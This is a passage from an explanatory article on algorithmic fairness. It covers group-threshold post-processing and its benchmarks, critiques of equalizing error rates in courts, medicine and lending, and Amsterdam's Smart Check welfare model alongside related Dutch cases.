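2. Ignore fairness and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy. This is the unprocessing step, and it reveals how accurate the decisions could be with those scores.
3. Do this for every model, and pick the one with the highest accuracy on records kept out of training.
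4. Post-process that one model several times, allowing a different maximum gap in error rates each time, starting from zero.
5. On a third set of records, compare the results with all the original models at the same size of gap.

The gap here is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

Cruz and Hardt compared 20 combinations of methods. Four were ordinary types of model with no fairness method, and the other 16 paired such a model with one of five fairness methods. Two of the five alter the data before training, and three change the training itself. For each of 11 tests, they trained 50 versions of each combination, or 11,000 models in total. Ten tests used five large datasets from a US census survey, each once with four racial groups and once with two. The tasks included predicting income and employment. The last test used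 a survey of medical care.

In all 11 tests, the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Calculating the thresholds usually took seconds, whereas two of the methods that change training took 10 to 100 times as long as training an ordinary model.

In three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method still produced the most accurate model after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt infer that the fairness methods had found better scores in these tasks. An organisation might therefore try several training methods, choose the most accurate scores, and then set the thresholds.

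Hardt was testing his own method, so he had an interest in the result. He and Cruz published their code and the results for every model. They also tuned the competing methods extensively, while post-processing has no settings to tune. But they could test only methods with usable software, which many published methods lack. Some of the tests were also easy. With two racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap below ten points in four of the five census tasks, and below one point in two. The medical survey had only 49,075 records, and its margins of error were wide enough to hide a real difference.

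All six datasets are tables with columns such as age and education. Models for such data often produce scores close to the true probabilities, which may be why nothing like the 2017 counterexample turned up. The study did not include images or text, so its results may not apply to face recognition or résumé screening.

An earlier comparison by Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, used four real policy problems instead of standard benchmarks. In each, an organisation could help only a fixed number of people. They chose thresholds that equalized the groups' true positive rates without changing the total number of people helped, converted these into a number of places for each group, and applied those numbers to people from a later period. Group thresholds consistently removed the disparities. The alternatives included deleting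 the protected attribute, resampling the training data in six ways, constraining the training, and choosing a separate model for each group. Many of them worked inconsistently. Lamba and colleagues had also developed the version of post-processing they tested, so neither comparison is fully independent.

### When the group labels are wrong

Post-processing needs to know people's groups twice, first to choose the rule and then to apply it. An organisation with no record of the groups can't use it at all, and one with unreliable records may choose the wrong rule. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, worked out when the correction still helps if the labels are wrong at the first stage but right at the second. They proved that it never widens a gap in error rates if two conditions hold:

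- Among people with the same true group and outcome, a wrong group label is unrelated to the model's prediction.
- For each outcome, the share of one group with the wrong label and the share of the other add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is itself 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet, since it allows almost half of the labels in each group to be wrong. But wrong labels weaken the correction. The model from the previous section has true positive rates of 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and a false positive rate of 20% in both. If 20% of the group labels are wrong at random, each recorded group contains some people from the other, and the true positive rates appear to be 76% and 64%. The bank corrects this smaller gap, so the real one falls from 20 points to about seven instead of zero. Because the correction is milder, the bank's error rate rises from 25% to about 28%,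 instead of the 30% it would reach with perfect labels.

If the bank also had to guess people's groups when applying the rule, and was wrong equally often, the gap would be about 11 points. Awasthi and colleagues left this case to future research.

The first condition fails more easily. In an experiment on census data, Awasthi and colleagues gave wrong group labels only to people whose outcome the model had predicted incorrectly. The correction then made the gap in error rates much larger, even with a moderate number of wrong labels. Lenders often have to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods. If people whose neighbourhood suggests the wrong race also tend to get unusual credit scores, the condition fails.

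The correction sometimes works even when the guesses it relies on are poor. Using data from a survey of drug use, the researchers guessed people's gender from two personality scores and were wrong 40% of the time. For a model that predicted amphetamine use, the correction reduced the gap in true positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, one of the gaps grew, but it also grew when the correction used people's correct gender, probably because the sample was small.

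### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Many colleges use early warning systems, which predict who is likely to drop out so that advisers can offer help. The college usually buys the software and can't change the model inside it, so it can do little more than adjust the predictions. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six adjustments on 168,550 records of first-semester students at a college in Ontario. They had no access to the vendor's model, so they trained one of the same general type and treated it as if they couldn't open it. The results come from the 42,138 records they set aside for testing.

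In this study, a positive prediction is that a student will complete their programme on time, and the college flags everyone else. The model's two possible mistakes are flagging a student who would finish on time anyway and missing one who wouldn't. The table shows how often it made each mistake before and after some of the adjustments.

| Method | Successful students flagged: domestic | Successful students flagged: international | Struggling students missed: domestic | Struggling students missed: international |
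|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 7.9% | 1.9% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 11.7% | 1.7% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias mitigation | 7.9% | 1.0% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 37.1% | 50.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Reject option, favoured group switched | 5.2% | 4.3% | 49.9% | 46.2% |

"Reject option" changes only uncertain predictions, making them favourable for the group it treats as disadvantaged and unfavourable for everyone else. "Bias mitigation" estimates how a student's prediction would change if they belonged to another group, and replaces the most affected predictions in the disadvantaged group. McConvey and colleagues programmed both methods to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. The smallest group was international students. The model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students, and both methods widened that gap.

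Bias mitigation took 706 international students off the list of flagged students, but it is debatable whether this helped them. A few of those who would succeed avoided an unnecessary and possibly stigmatising flag, but the college would now miss 77% of the struggling ones instead of 56%. If being flagged mainly brings help, the method harmed international students, even though they were the group it favoured.

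The researchers then ran both methods again, this time favouring the group with fewer predictions of success. Bias mitigation changed nothing. Reject option came close to equalized odds (last row of the table), and the study's figures imply that overall accuracy fell by only about 0.4 percentage points. But while it correctly identified more of the domestic students who would succeed, it identified fewer of those who were struggling, half of whom the college would now miss.

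Group-balanced thresholds predict success for about half of each group, whatever the group's real success rate. The college would therefore have to flag about half of its students, far more than its advisers could meet with. Two other methods changed few or no predictions for most groups.

The sixth method, MBS, had to bring the true positive rates of women, men and students of unknown gender within five points of each other. It did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling women whom the college would miss rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. The gap between women and men was already only 3.5 points, so the group of unknown gender probably caused this change. That group had 42 students in the test data, of whom 18 succeeded. Changing the prediction for one of those 18 moves the group's true positive rate by 5.6 points, more than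 the gap the researchers allowed.

None of the six methods is Hardt, Price and Srebro's procedure, which compares the groups' error rates directly, without anyone having to specify which group is disadvantaged. The misdirected corrections are therefore evidence against two implementations, not against group thresholds in general. Group-balanced thresholds aim for demographic parity, so their result also provides little evidence about equal error rates.

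The result for MBS is more relevant, because equal opportunity places no limit on how many struggling students a college misses. Hardt's procedure minimizes expected loss, so a college could discourage misses by assigning them a high loss. The college would still have to estimate a true positive rate from 18 people.

### From benchmarks to institutions

Small groups also caused problems in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026). The paper tested a widely used program for setting group thresholds, using models from areas such as lending, health care and education. The program improved fairness in nine of 14 cases where the gap in acceptance rates was above 20 points, but made things worse in three of the four cases where the gap was below five points.

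All five failures among the large gaps turned into improvements when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the thresholds on records the model had not trained on. A model is usually more accurate on its training records than on new people, so thresholds chosen on those records can be wrong. The program also gave different results when he ran it twice on the same data, because it decides some cases by lottery and he had not fixed the random numbers.

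More sophisticated corrections also need good estimates. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) developed a form of post-processing that keeps the gaps in acceptance rates, error rates and predictive values small at the same time. It worked on COMPAS and census data with little loss of accuracy, but they warn that estimating thresholds can be very sensitive to noise. Woodworth and colleagues' analysis shows that reliably detecting a gap depends on the number of records for the rarest combination of group and outcome, and that a gap half as large takes about four times as many.

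These results are compatible. If the scores are accurate, the group labels are reliable and every group has many records, group thresholds equalize error rates and lose no more accuracy than any other method Cruz and Hardt tested. Their census datasets had between 600,000 and 2.3 million records, and they could choose the most accurate of 1,000 models. The college also had a large dataset, but it had only a few dozen test records for one of its groups. A real college would also have to accept whatever scores its supplier provided.

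Equalizing the error rates may also change how many students a college flags. This doesn't matter in a benchmark, but at a college it can leave advisers with more students than they can see. The version that Lamba and colleagues tested avoids this by keeping the number of flagged students fixed.

The outcomes are also less certain. The Ontario college counted students who transferred elsewhere as unsuccessful, and the researchers had no records of which students had received help. Some students may have succeeded only because an adviser stepped in, and a method that equalizes error rates would count flagging them as a mistake.

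## Objections to equalizing error rates

An organization with good data and a sound method can equalize its error rates and still make worse decisions. Some critics describe fair systems with unequal error rates, which would mean that fairness does not require equal rates. Others describe systems that cause harm despite having equal error rates, or cases where equalizing the rates makes some people worse off.

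### When risk is spread differently within groups

Suppose a court flags every defendant whose estimated risk of reoffending is above 50%. The estimates are exactly right in both groups, so 10% of defendants with an estimated risk of 10% reoffend, as do 60% of those with an estimated risk of 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 10% risk | 50 | 80 |
| People at 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
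| Don't reoffend | 65 | 80 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |

Being flagged harms a person, so equal opportunity would require equal false positive rates here. The rates are 31% in group A and 10% in the other group, although the court applies the same rule to everyone and a given score indicates the same risk in both groups. The rates differ only because more of group A is at high risk.

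Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, where a small change in a person's risk would change the decision. They argue that fairness depends on holding people at the margin to the same standard, but an error rate also includes people far from it.

Equalizing the rates means giving up that standard. The court could either flag only about 16 of the 50 high-risk people in group A, chosen by lottery, or flag about 18 people in group B whose risk is only 10%.

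Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated the effect of equalizing false positive rates in Broward County, using the risk of arrest for a violent offence. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which means detaining anyone with a risk of at least 25%. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalize the false positive rates is to set the threshold at 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but that would widen the gap between the rates and contradict the paper's explanation.) The court would jail a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If most violent crime takes place within communities, Black residents would also suffer more of it.

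Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded the paper and added a medical example. They estimated the risk of diabetes for about 15,000 American adults and applied a recommended rule to test anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). Among people without diabetes, the rule tests 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans. To equalize these rates, doctors would have to skip some Asian Americans who should have the test or test some white Americans who shouldn't.

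Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that such cases are typical. If risk varies smoothly within each group, then for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy with the best overall results violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that a combination picked at random would have no chance of being an exception. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't show how large a gap to expect.

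A defender of equal error rates can reply that a person's estimated risk depends on what the court has measured. Suppose one more question would split group A's 50 high-risk people into 30 with a risk of 90% and 20 with a risk of 15%. The same number reoffend, but group A's false positive rate falls from 31% to 5%, below group B's. A high false positive rate can therefore indicate that the court lacks information that would show which people are unlikely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that the available features determine how risk is spread around a group's average.

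But worse information can lower the rate too. If the court ignored everything it knew about the individuals in group A, all 100 would get the group's average score of 35%. It would flag none of them, and the false positive rate would be zero. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly blurred the scores of Black defendants in the Broward County data, a little at a time. The original scores ranked a random Black reoffender above a random Black non-reoffender 76% of the time, about as often as for white defendants (75%). Guessing would give 50%. The false positive rates became equal only when the figure for Black defendants had fallen to 57%.

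This weakens Hardt, Price and Srebro's argument that their constraints reward better predictions. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy this way than equal opportunity, because a court that flags nobody in group A also misses all 35 of the group's reoffenders.

A group's false positive rate can improve because the group is treated worse. If police arrested another 100 people from group A for minor offences, all with a 10% risk, the court would release them and the group's rate would fall from 31% to 13%. Nobody would be better off, and 100 more people would have been arrested.

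Another reply is that the diabetes example is unusually favourable to the critics. The patient bears the burden of an unnecessary test and gains from an early diagnosis, and a clinic can test as many people as it likes. A bank or a court makes decisions about people whose interests conflict with its own. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be justified if mistakes harm one group more, if places are limited, or if lending could improve the long-run distribution of wealth. They think the decision maker should weigh these effects directly, and they see no reason to expect equal error rates to balance them correctly.

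The diabetes rule serves each patient as well as the available information allows, but it would fail a test that required equal error rates. This is enough to reject equal error rates as a general requirement. A bill proposed in Idaho in 2019 would have required them for pretrial risk assessments, but it did not pass.

### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which the groups have equal base rates. Each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

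In Hedden's example, room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, he assumes that the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
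| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| All mistakes | 20% | 40% |

Hedden considered 11 statistical criteria that researchers had proposed, including all the ones in the table except the base rate. His argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The algorithm that reads the coins is perfectly fair. It uses only the relevant evidence, it ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could predict better.
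3. It violates every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.

It follows that fairness requires none of the ten criteria other than calibration. Hedden argues for calibration separately and does not claim that the example proves it necessary. His reason is that if the same score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, people would have to interpret it differently depending on someone's group.

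Most replies dispute that conclusions about coins apply to people. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The label on a coin describes only that coin, whereas most machine learning predicts what one person will do from the records of others. They consider these morally different kinds of prediction, which may need different fairness constraints.

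Hedden anticipated part of this with a second version, in which the algorithm predicts something like loan default from ordinary features and people again go to the rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between rooms, even though nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. But Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room assignment, affects people's schooling, income and contact with the police. Someone could therefore accept his argument about rooms and still hold that error rates should be equal between races. The diabetes example is a better reply to that position because its groups are real.

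Hedden's conclusion is also limited to predictions. He suggests that when a fair algorithm leads to an unjust result, the best response may be to leave the algorithm alone and change how people act on its predictions, for instance by using different thresholds for different groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro's correction takes this approach.

Other philosophers doubt that calibration deserves its special status. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that in ordinary hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration necessarily makes a judgement unfair, and argues that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If so, correcting unequal false positive rates remains an option even when it makes scores less well calibrated.

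Calibration is also too weak to guarantee fairness, as Hedden accepts. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. It scores people by postcode alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can refuse reliable Black applicants because their neighbours default.

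A score that is calibrated across one pair of groups may not be calibrated across another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Correcting this would mean taking sex into account, which many people would also call unfair.

One might hope to keep equal error rates by replacing calibration with something weaker. Base rate tracking requires only that the average scores of two groups differ by as much as their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that this conflicts with equalized odds too, except in trivial cases. The reason is short. Let x be the average score of people for whom the outcome is false and y the average for whom it is true, both the same in every group. A group with base rate p then has an average score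 of x + p(y − x), so the averages of two groups differ by

(p₁ − p₂)(y − x).

When the base rates differ, this equals p₁ − p₂ only if y − x is 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, that requires perfect predictions.

### Equal rates for the wrong outcome

Suppose a hospital wants to find ill people who need extra help, but trains its model to predict high costs, as in the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Two groups each contain 100 ill people. In group A, 80 of them have high costs. In group B, where people get less treatment, only 40 do. The model finds 75% of the high-cost patients in each group and none of the other ill people.

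| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 100 |
| Ill people with high costs | 80 | 40 |
| Ill people the model finds | 60 | 30 |
| True positive rate, measured by cost | 75% | 75% |
| True positive rate, measured by illness | 60% | 30% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity for cost, but the hospital reaches twice as many ill people in group A as in the other group. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because a perfect model of cost would identify 80 ill people in group A and 40 in the other group, widening the gap from 30 people to 40.

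Imposing equal opportunity could even do harm. If the model had originally found 90% of the high-cost patients in group B, it would have reached 36 ill people. Lowering that rate to 75% to match group A would satisfy the constraint but turn six of them away.

The reply is that the label is at fault. Applied to illness instead of cost, the same test gives 60% for one group and 30% for the other, which reveals the problem. A hospital could examine a random sample of patients from each group, compare the model's decisions with the results, and correct the thresholds or change the target. Calibration has the same weakness, since a score can be perfectly calibrated to cost rather than illness. Demographic parity would have detected the gap in this example because it ignores the label, but it would be misleading if one group were in fact ill more often.

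Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome a model should predict. For crime, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent offences instead of all arrests, because researchers believe that police record violent crime more evenly across races. This reduces the distortion from uneven recording but doesn't show how much remains.

### What a loan does to the borrower

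Error rates describe one round of decisions, but a loan can change the borrower's prospects. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean et al., 2018), Hardt and four colleagues asked whether demographic parity and equal opportunity improve the average credit score of the disadvantaged group.

In their model, a person's chance of repaying, ρ, depends only on their credit score. Repaying a loan raises the score and defaulting lowers it, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. With a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, the values in their credit simulations, the average effect of a loan is

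Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ).

A loan benefits a borrower on average if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds, and does more harm than good below that. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan breaks even only at 80%. Borrowers between 67% and 80% would therefore benefit on average from loans that the bank doesn't want to make.

The group's average change is found by multiplying, for each score, the share of the group with that score by their chance of getting a loan and by Δ, then adding up the results. For example, a disadvantaged group might have 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

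| Loans | Future repayers who get a loan | Average change in score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | +10.5 | The bank's most profitable choice |
| 50 | 62% | +16.1 | Best for the group |
| 65 | 73% | +10.5 | No better than the bank's own choice |
| 93 | 95% | 0 | Stagnation |
| 100 | 100% | −2.6 | Scores fall |

A fairness constraint helps the group if it leads to between 20 and 65 loans. Above 65, the group gains less than it would have without the constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above 93, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

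The number of loans the bank makes in one group depends on the other group. If the other group is much larger, changing its threshold is expensive, so the bank will mostly adjust the smaller group's threshold. Under equal opportunity, a bank that approves 62% of future repayers in the large group would make about 50 loans in the small one, which is the best possible number. If it approves 95% of them, it would make about 93 loans in the small group, and the average score would not rise.

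Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 30 of its 100 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 10% chance. In another group of 100, half have a 90% chance and half have a 60% chance. The bank lends to 30 people in the first group and 50 in the second, so 80% of future repayers in the first group get loans, but only 60% in the second. The cheapest way for the bank to equalize these rates is to refuse about eight of the 30. Demographic parity can't have this effect, because it compares the share of each group that gets loans.

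Liu and colleagues then applied their model to the 2003 credit data that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was more cautious with everyone, and demographic parity did not lower the average. Neither equal opportunity nor unconstrained profit maximization lowered it in either case. The theory shows that equal opportunity can lower the average with other data, and that neither constraint is always better.

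Measurement error strengthens the case for a fairness constraint. If a bank underestimates how reliably a disadvantaged group repays, it lends them too little, so it can increase lending further before the loans do harm.

Liu and colleagues also propose a more direct alternative: raise the group's average score as much as possible while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example of 100 people, the bank would stop at 50 loans if that limit is high enough. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees (2022)* extends this idea to training. The developer chooses a measure of long-term harm, g, and looks for the most accurate model for which g is zero or less. Both approaches need good evidence about how decisions affect people later, which a lender may not have.

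### Later work on long-run effects

The assumption that a refusal does no harm matters. *FairSense (2025)* points out that a rejected applicant may apply to several other lenders, whose credit checks lower the person's score further. A system that satisfies demographic parity at first can therefore become unfair as the disadvantaged group's scores fall.

The number of loans that count as harmful depends heavily on how many points a refused applicant is assumed to lose. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, assume a loss of 50 points in their main simulations. With the same gain for repaying and loss for defaulting as before, a loan is then better than a refusal for anyone whose chance of repaying is above 44%, instead of 67%. Even the 50 riskiest people in the example of 100 would lose less on average from a loan (37.5 points) than from a refusal.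 Liu and colleagues thought a refusal had a small effect compared with a default, so 50 points may be too high.

Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a fairer policy could also be better for the bank. Suppose the bank lends to an applicant on whom it expects to break even. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan should be profitable. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time. Lending slightly more generously now therefore gives the bank a better set of applicants later.

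They tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on the 2003 data, assuming that a default cost the bank five times what a repaid loan earned. In one version, the bank gave some weight to reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group. Lowering the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 reduced both their rejections and the bank's later losses, and the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. In another version, the bank tried to make the rejection rates equal, so it also rejected more white applicants. In that version, its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

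This favours helping the disadvantaged group over holding back the other one, but the simulations count the bank's losses only in the second round and leave out its losses on the first loans. They also measure fairness by rejection rates, so they are more relevant to demographic parity than to equal opportunity, although the theory covers a version of both.

A bank can gain from lending that harms its borrowers. In a further simulation, a default lowered a borrower's credit score by 150 points and nothing could raise it. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, they became less creditworthy and its decisions became more accurate, because defaulters' scores fell so far that refusing them next time was usually correct. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have recorded this as an improvement.

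Such effects also occur outside lending. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, classifies the ways a model's decisions can feed back into its later data and identifies cases where a fairness constraint leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

### What a gap in error rates can still reveal

The diabetes and coin examples show that equal error rates should not be required, because a system can have unequal error rates without treating anyone unfairly. The hospital and lending examples still allow unequal rates to serve as a warning sign, but they show that an organisation with equal rates may still be predicting the wrong outcome or making loans that hurt the borrowers.

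Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on how risk is distributed. In the court example, an investigator who found error rates of 31% and 10% could first check whether people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. If they do, the investigator could then look for missing information that would separate the 20 innocent people from the 30 reoffenders who share their score. The investigator would also need to ask whether police record offences equally well in both groups, and how a flag affects the person who gets one.

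If unequal error rates don't reveal a fault in the algorithm, the remedy may lie outside it. Hedden compares the situation to that of a city whose congestion charge falls hardest on poorer drivers. The city could drop the charge or add complicated exemptions, but it could also keep the charge and cut income tax for people on low wages.

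## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam is one of the few organisations that have tried to equalize errors in a system that judges real people and then let outsiders examine the results. Its model, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for investigation. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt rather than catch fraudsters, since anyone overpaid has to repay the money. The city tried the model on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

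### The childcare scandal and Rotterdam

Amsterdam's officials knew how badly such a system could go wrong. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents for the risk of childcare benefit fraud. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using nationality. It is less clear how many of the false accusations began with the model, because officials also selected parents in other ways.

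From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of them a year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, which had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists made copies of the training data that differed in only one respect and compared the scores. When they listed everyone as having poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they listed everyone as having good Dutch. When they listed everyone as a woman, it flagged 1.25 times as many as when they listed everyone as a man.

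Age affected the score more than anything else, and younger people got higher scores. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. By Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could show whom the model flagged but not how often it was wrong about each group. The city suspended the model after finding bias that it could not remove.

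### Fifteen features and 3,400 investigations

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city designed Smart Check to make this decision instead of the caseworker, and hoped it would send fewer people to investigators and find more errors. According to a projection in one internal document, it would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

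Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. The city's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned city developers that leaving out such attributes often fails.

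The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had merited investigation. This category included honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee in that department checked whether the application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third person in a different department decided whether to pay the benefit.

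### What the city tried to equalize

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the city's measure of fairness, the false positive share:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / all applicants in the group.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected a measure based on how often flags were wrong, because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The original model did badly on the city's measure, but its results are quite different on other measures.

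| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Equal opportunity for honest applicants would require equal false positive rates, and the city's measure is not the same. If p is the share of a group whose applications merit investigation, then

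false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p).

The figures in the table imply that p was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, it would have met its target. But the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would have been about a third more likely to face an investigation.

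The two measures are much closer when few applications merit investigation. If p were 3% in one group and 6% in another, equal false positive shares of 10% would mean false positive rates of 10.3% and 10.6%. Among ordinary applicants, the city's measure may therefore have been a reasonable substitute for equal opportunity. It is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to check the people it flags. A false positive rate would also require knowing how many of the others had made no mistake.

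### The first test and the correction

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens 30% more often than Dutch ones, people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women.

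The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. According to a letter from the municipal government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020), city councillors had already asked how the welfare department prevented bias in handling applications.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others. For example, suppose the records contain 100 people of each kind of nationality, and that 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones merited investigation. Weights can make both groups count as 50 and 50:

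| Past case | Number | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict the label, so the model gains less from features that stand in for it. The numbers are invented, but the city moved the weights in these directions. Reweighting doesn't require the city to look up an applicant's nationality when it makes a decision. Group thresholds do, although they did at least as well as other methods in Cruz and Hardt's benchmark tests. Because reweighting changes the balance of the labels and doesn't directly change the errors, the developers had to test the new model to see whether the gap had closed.

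The correction almost completely closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The false positive rate was already higher for full-time parents than for people without children, and that difference grew. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

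The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been right more often, and making the model less likely to flag them would tend to leave only the clearest cases. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the point when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

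### The live pilot

The pilot took place in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree about the exact months. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | More often wrongly flagged: nationality | More often wrongly flagged: sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
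| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and that its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, instead reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If the model flagged more people and was right no more often, it must have produced more false positives, so the two accounts can't both be correct about the same comparison.

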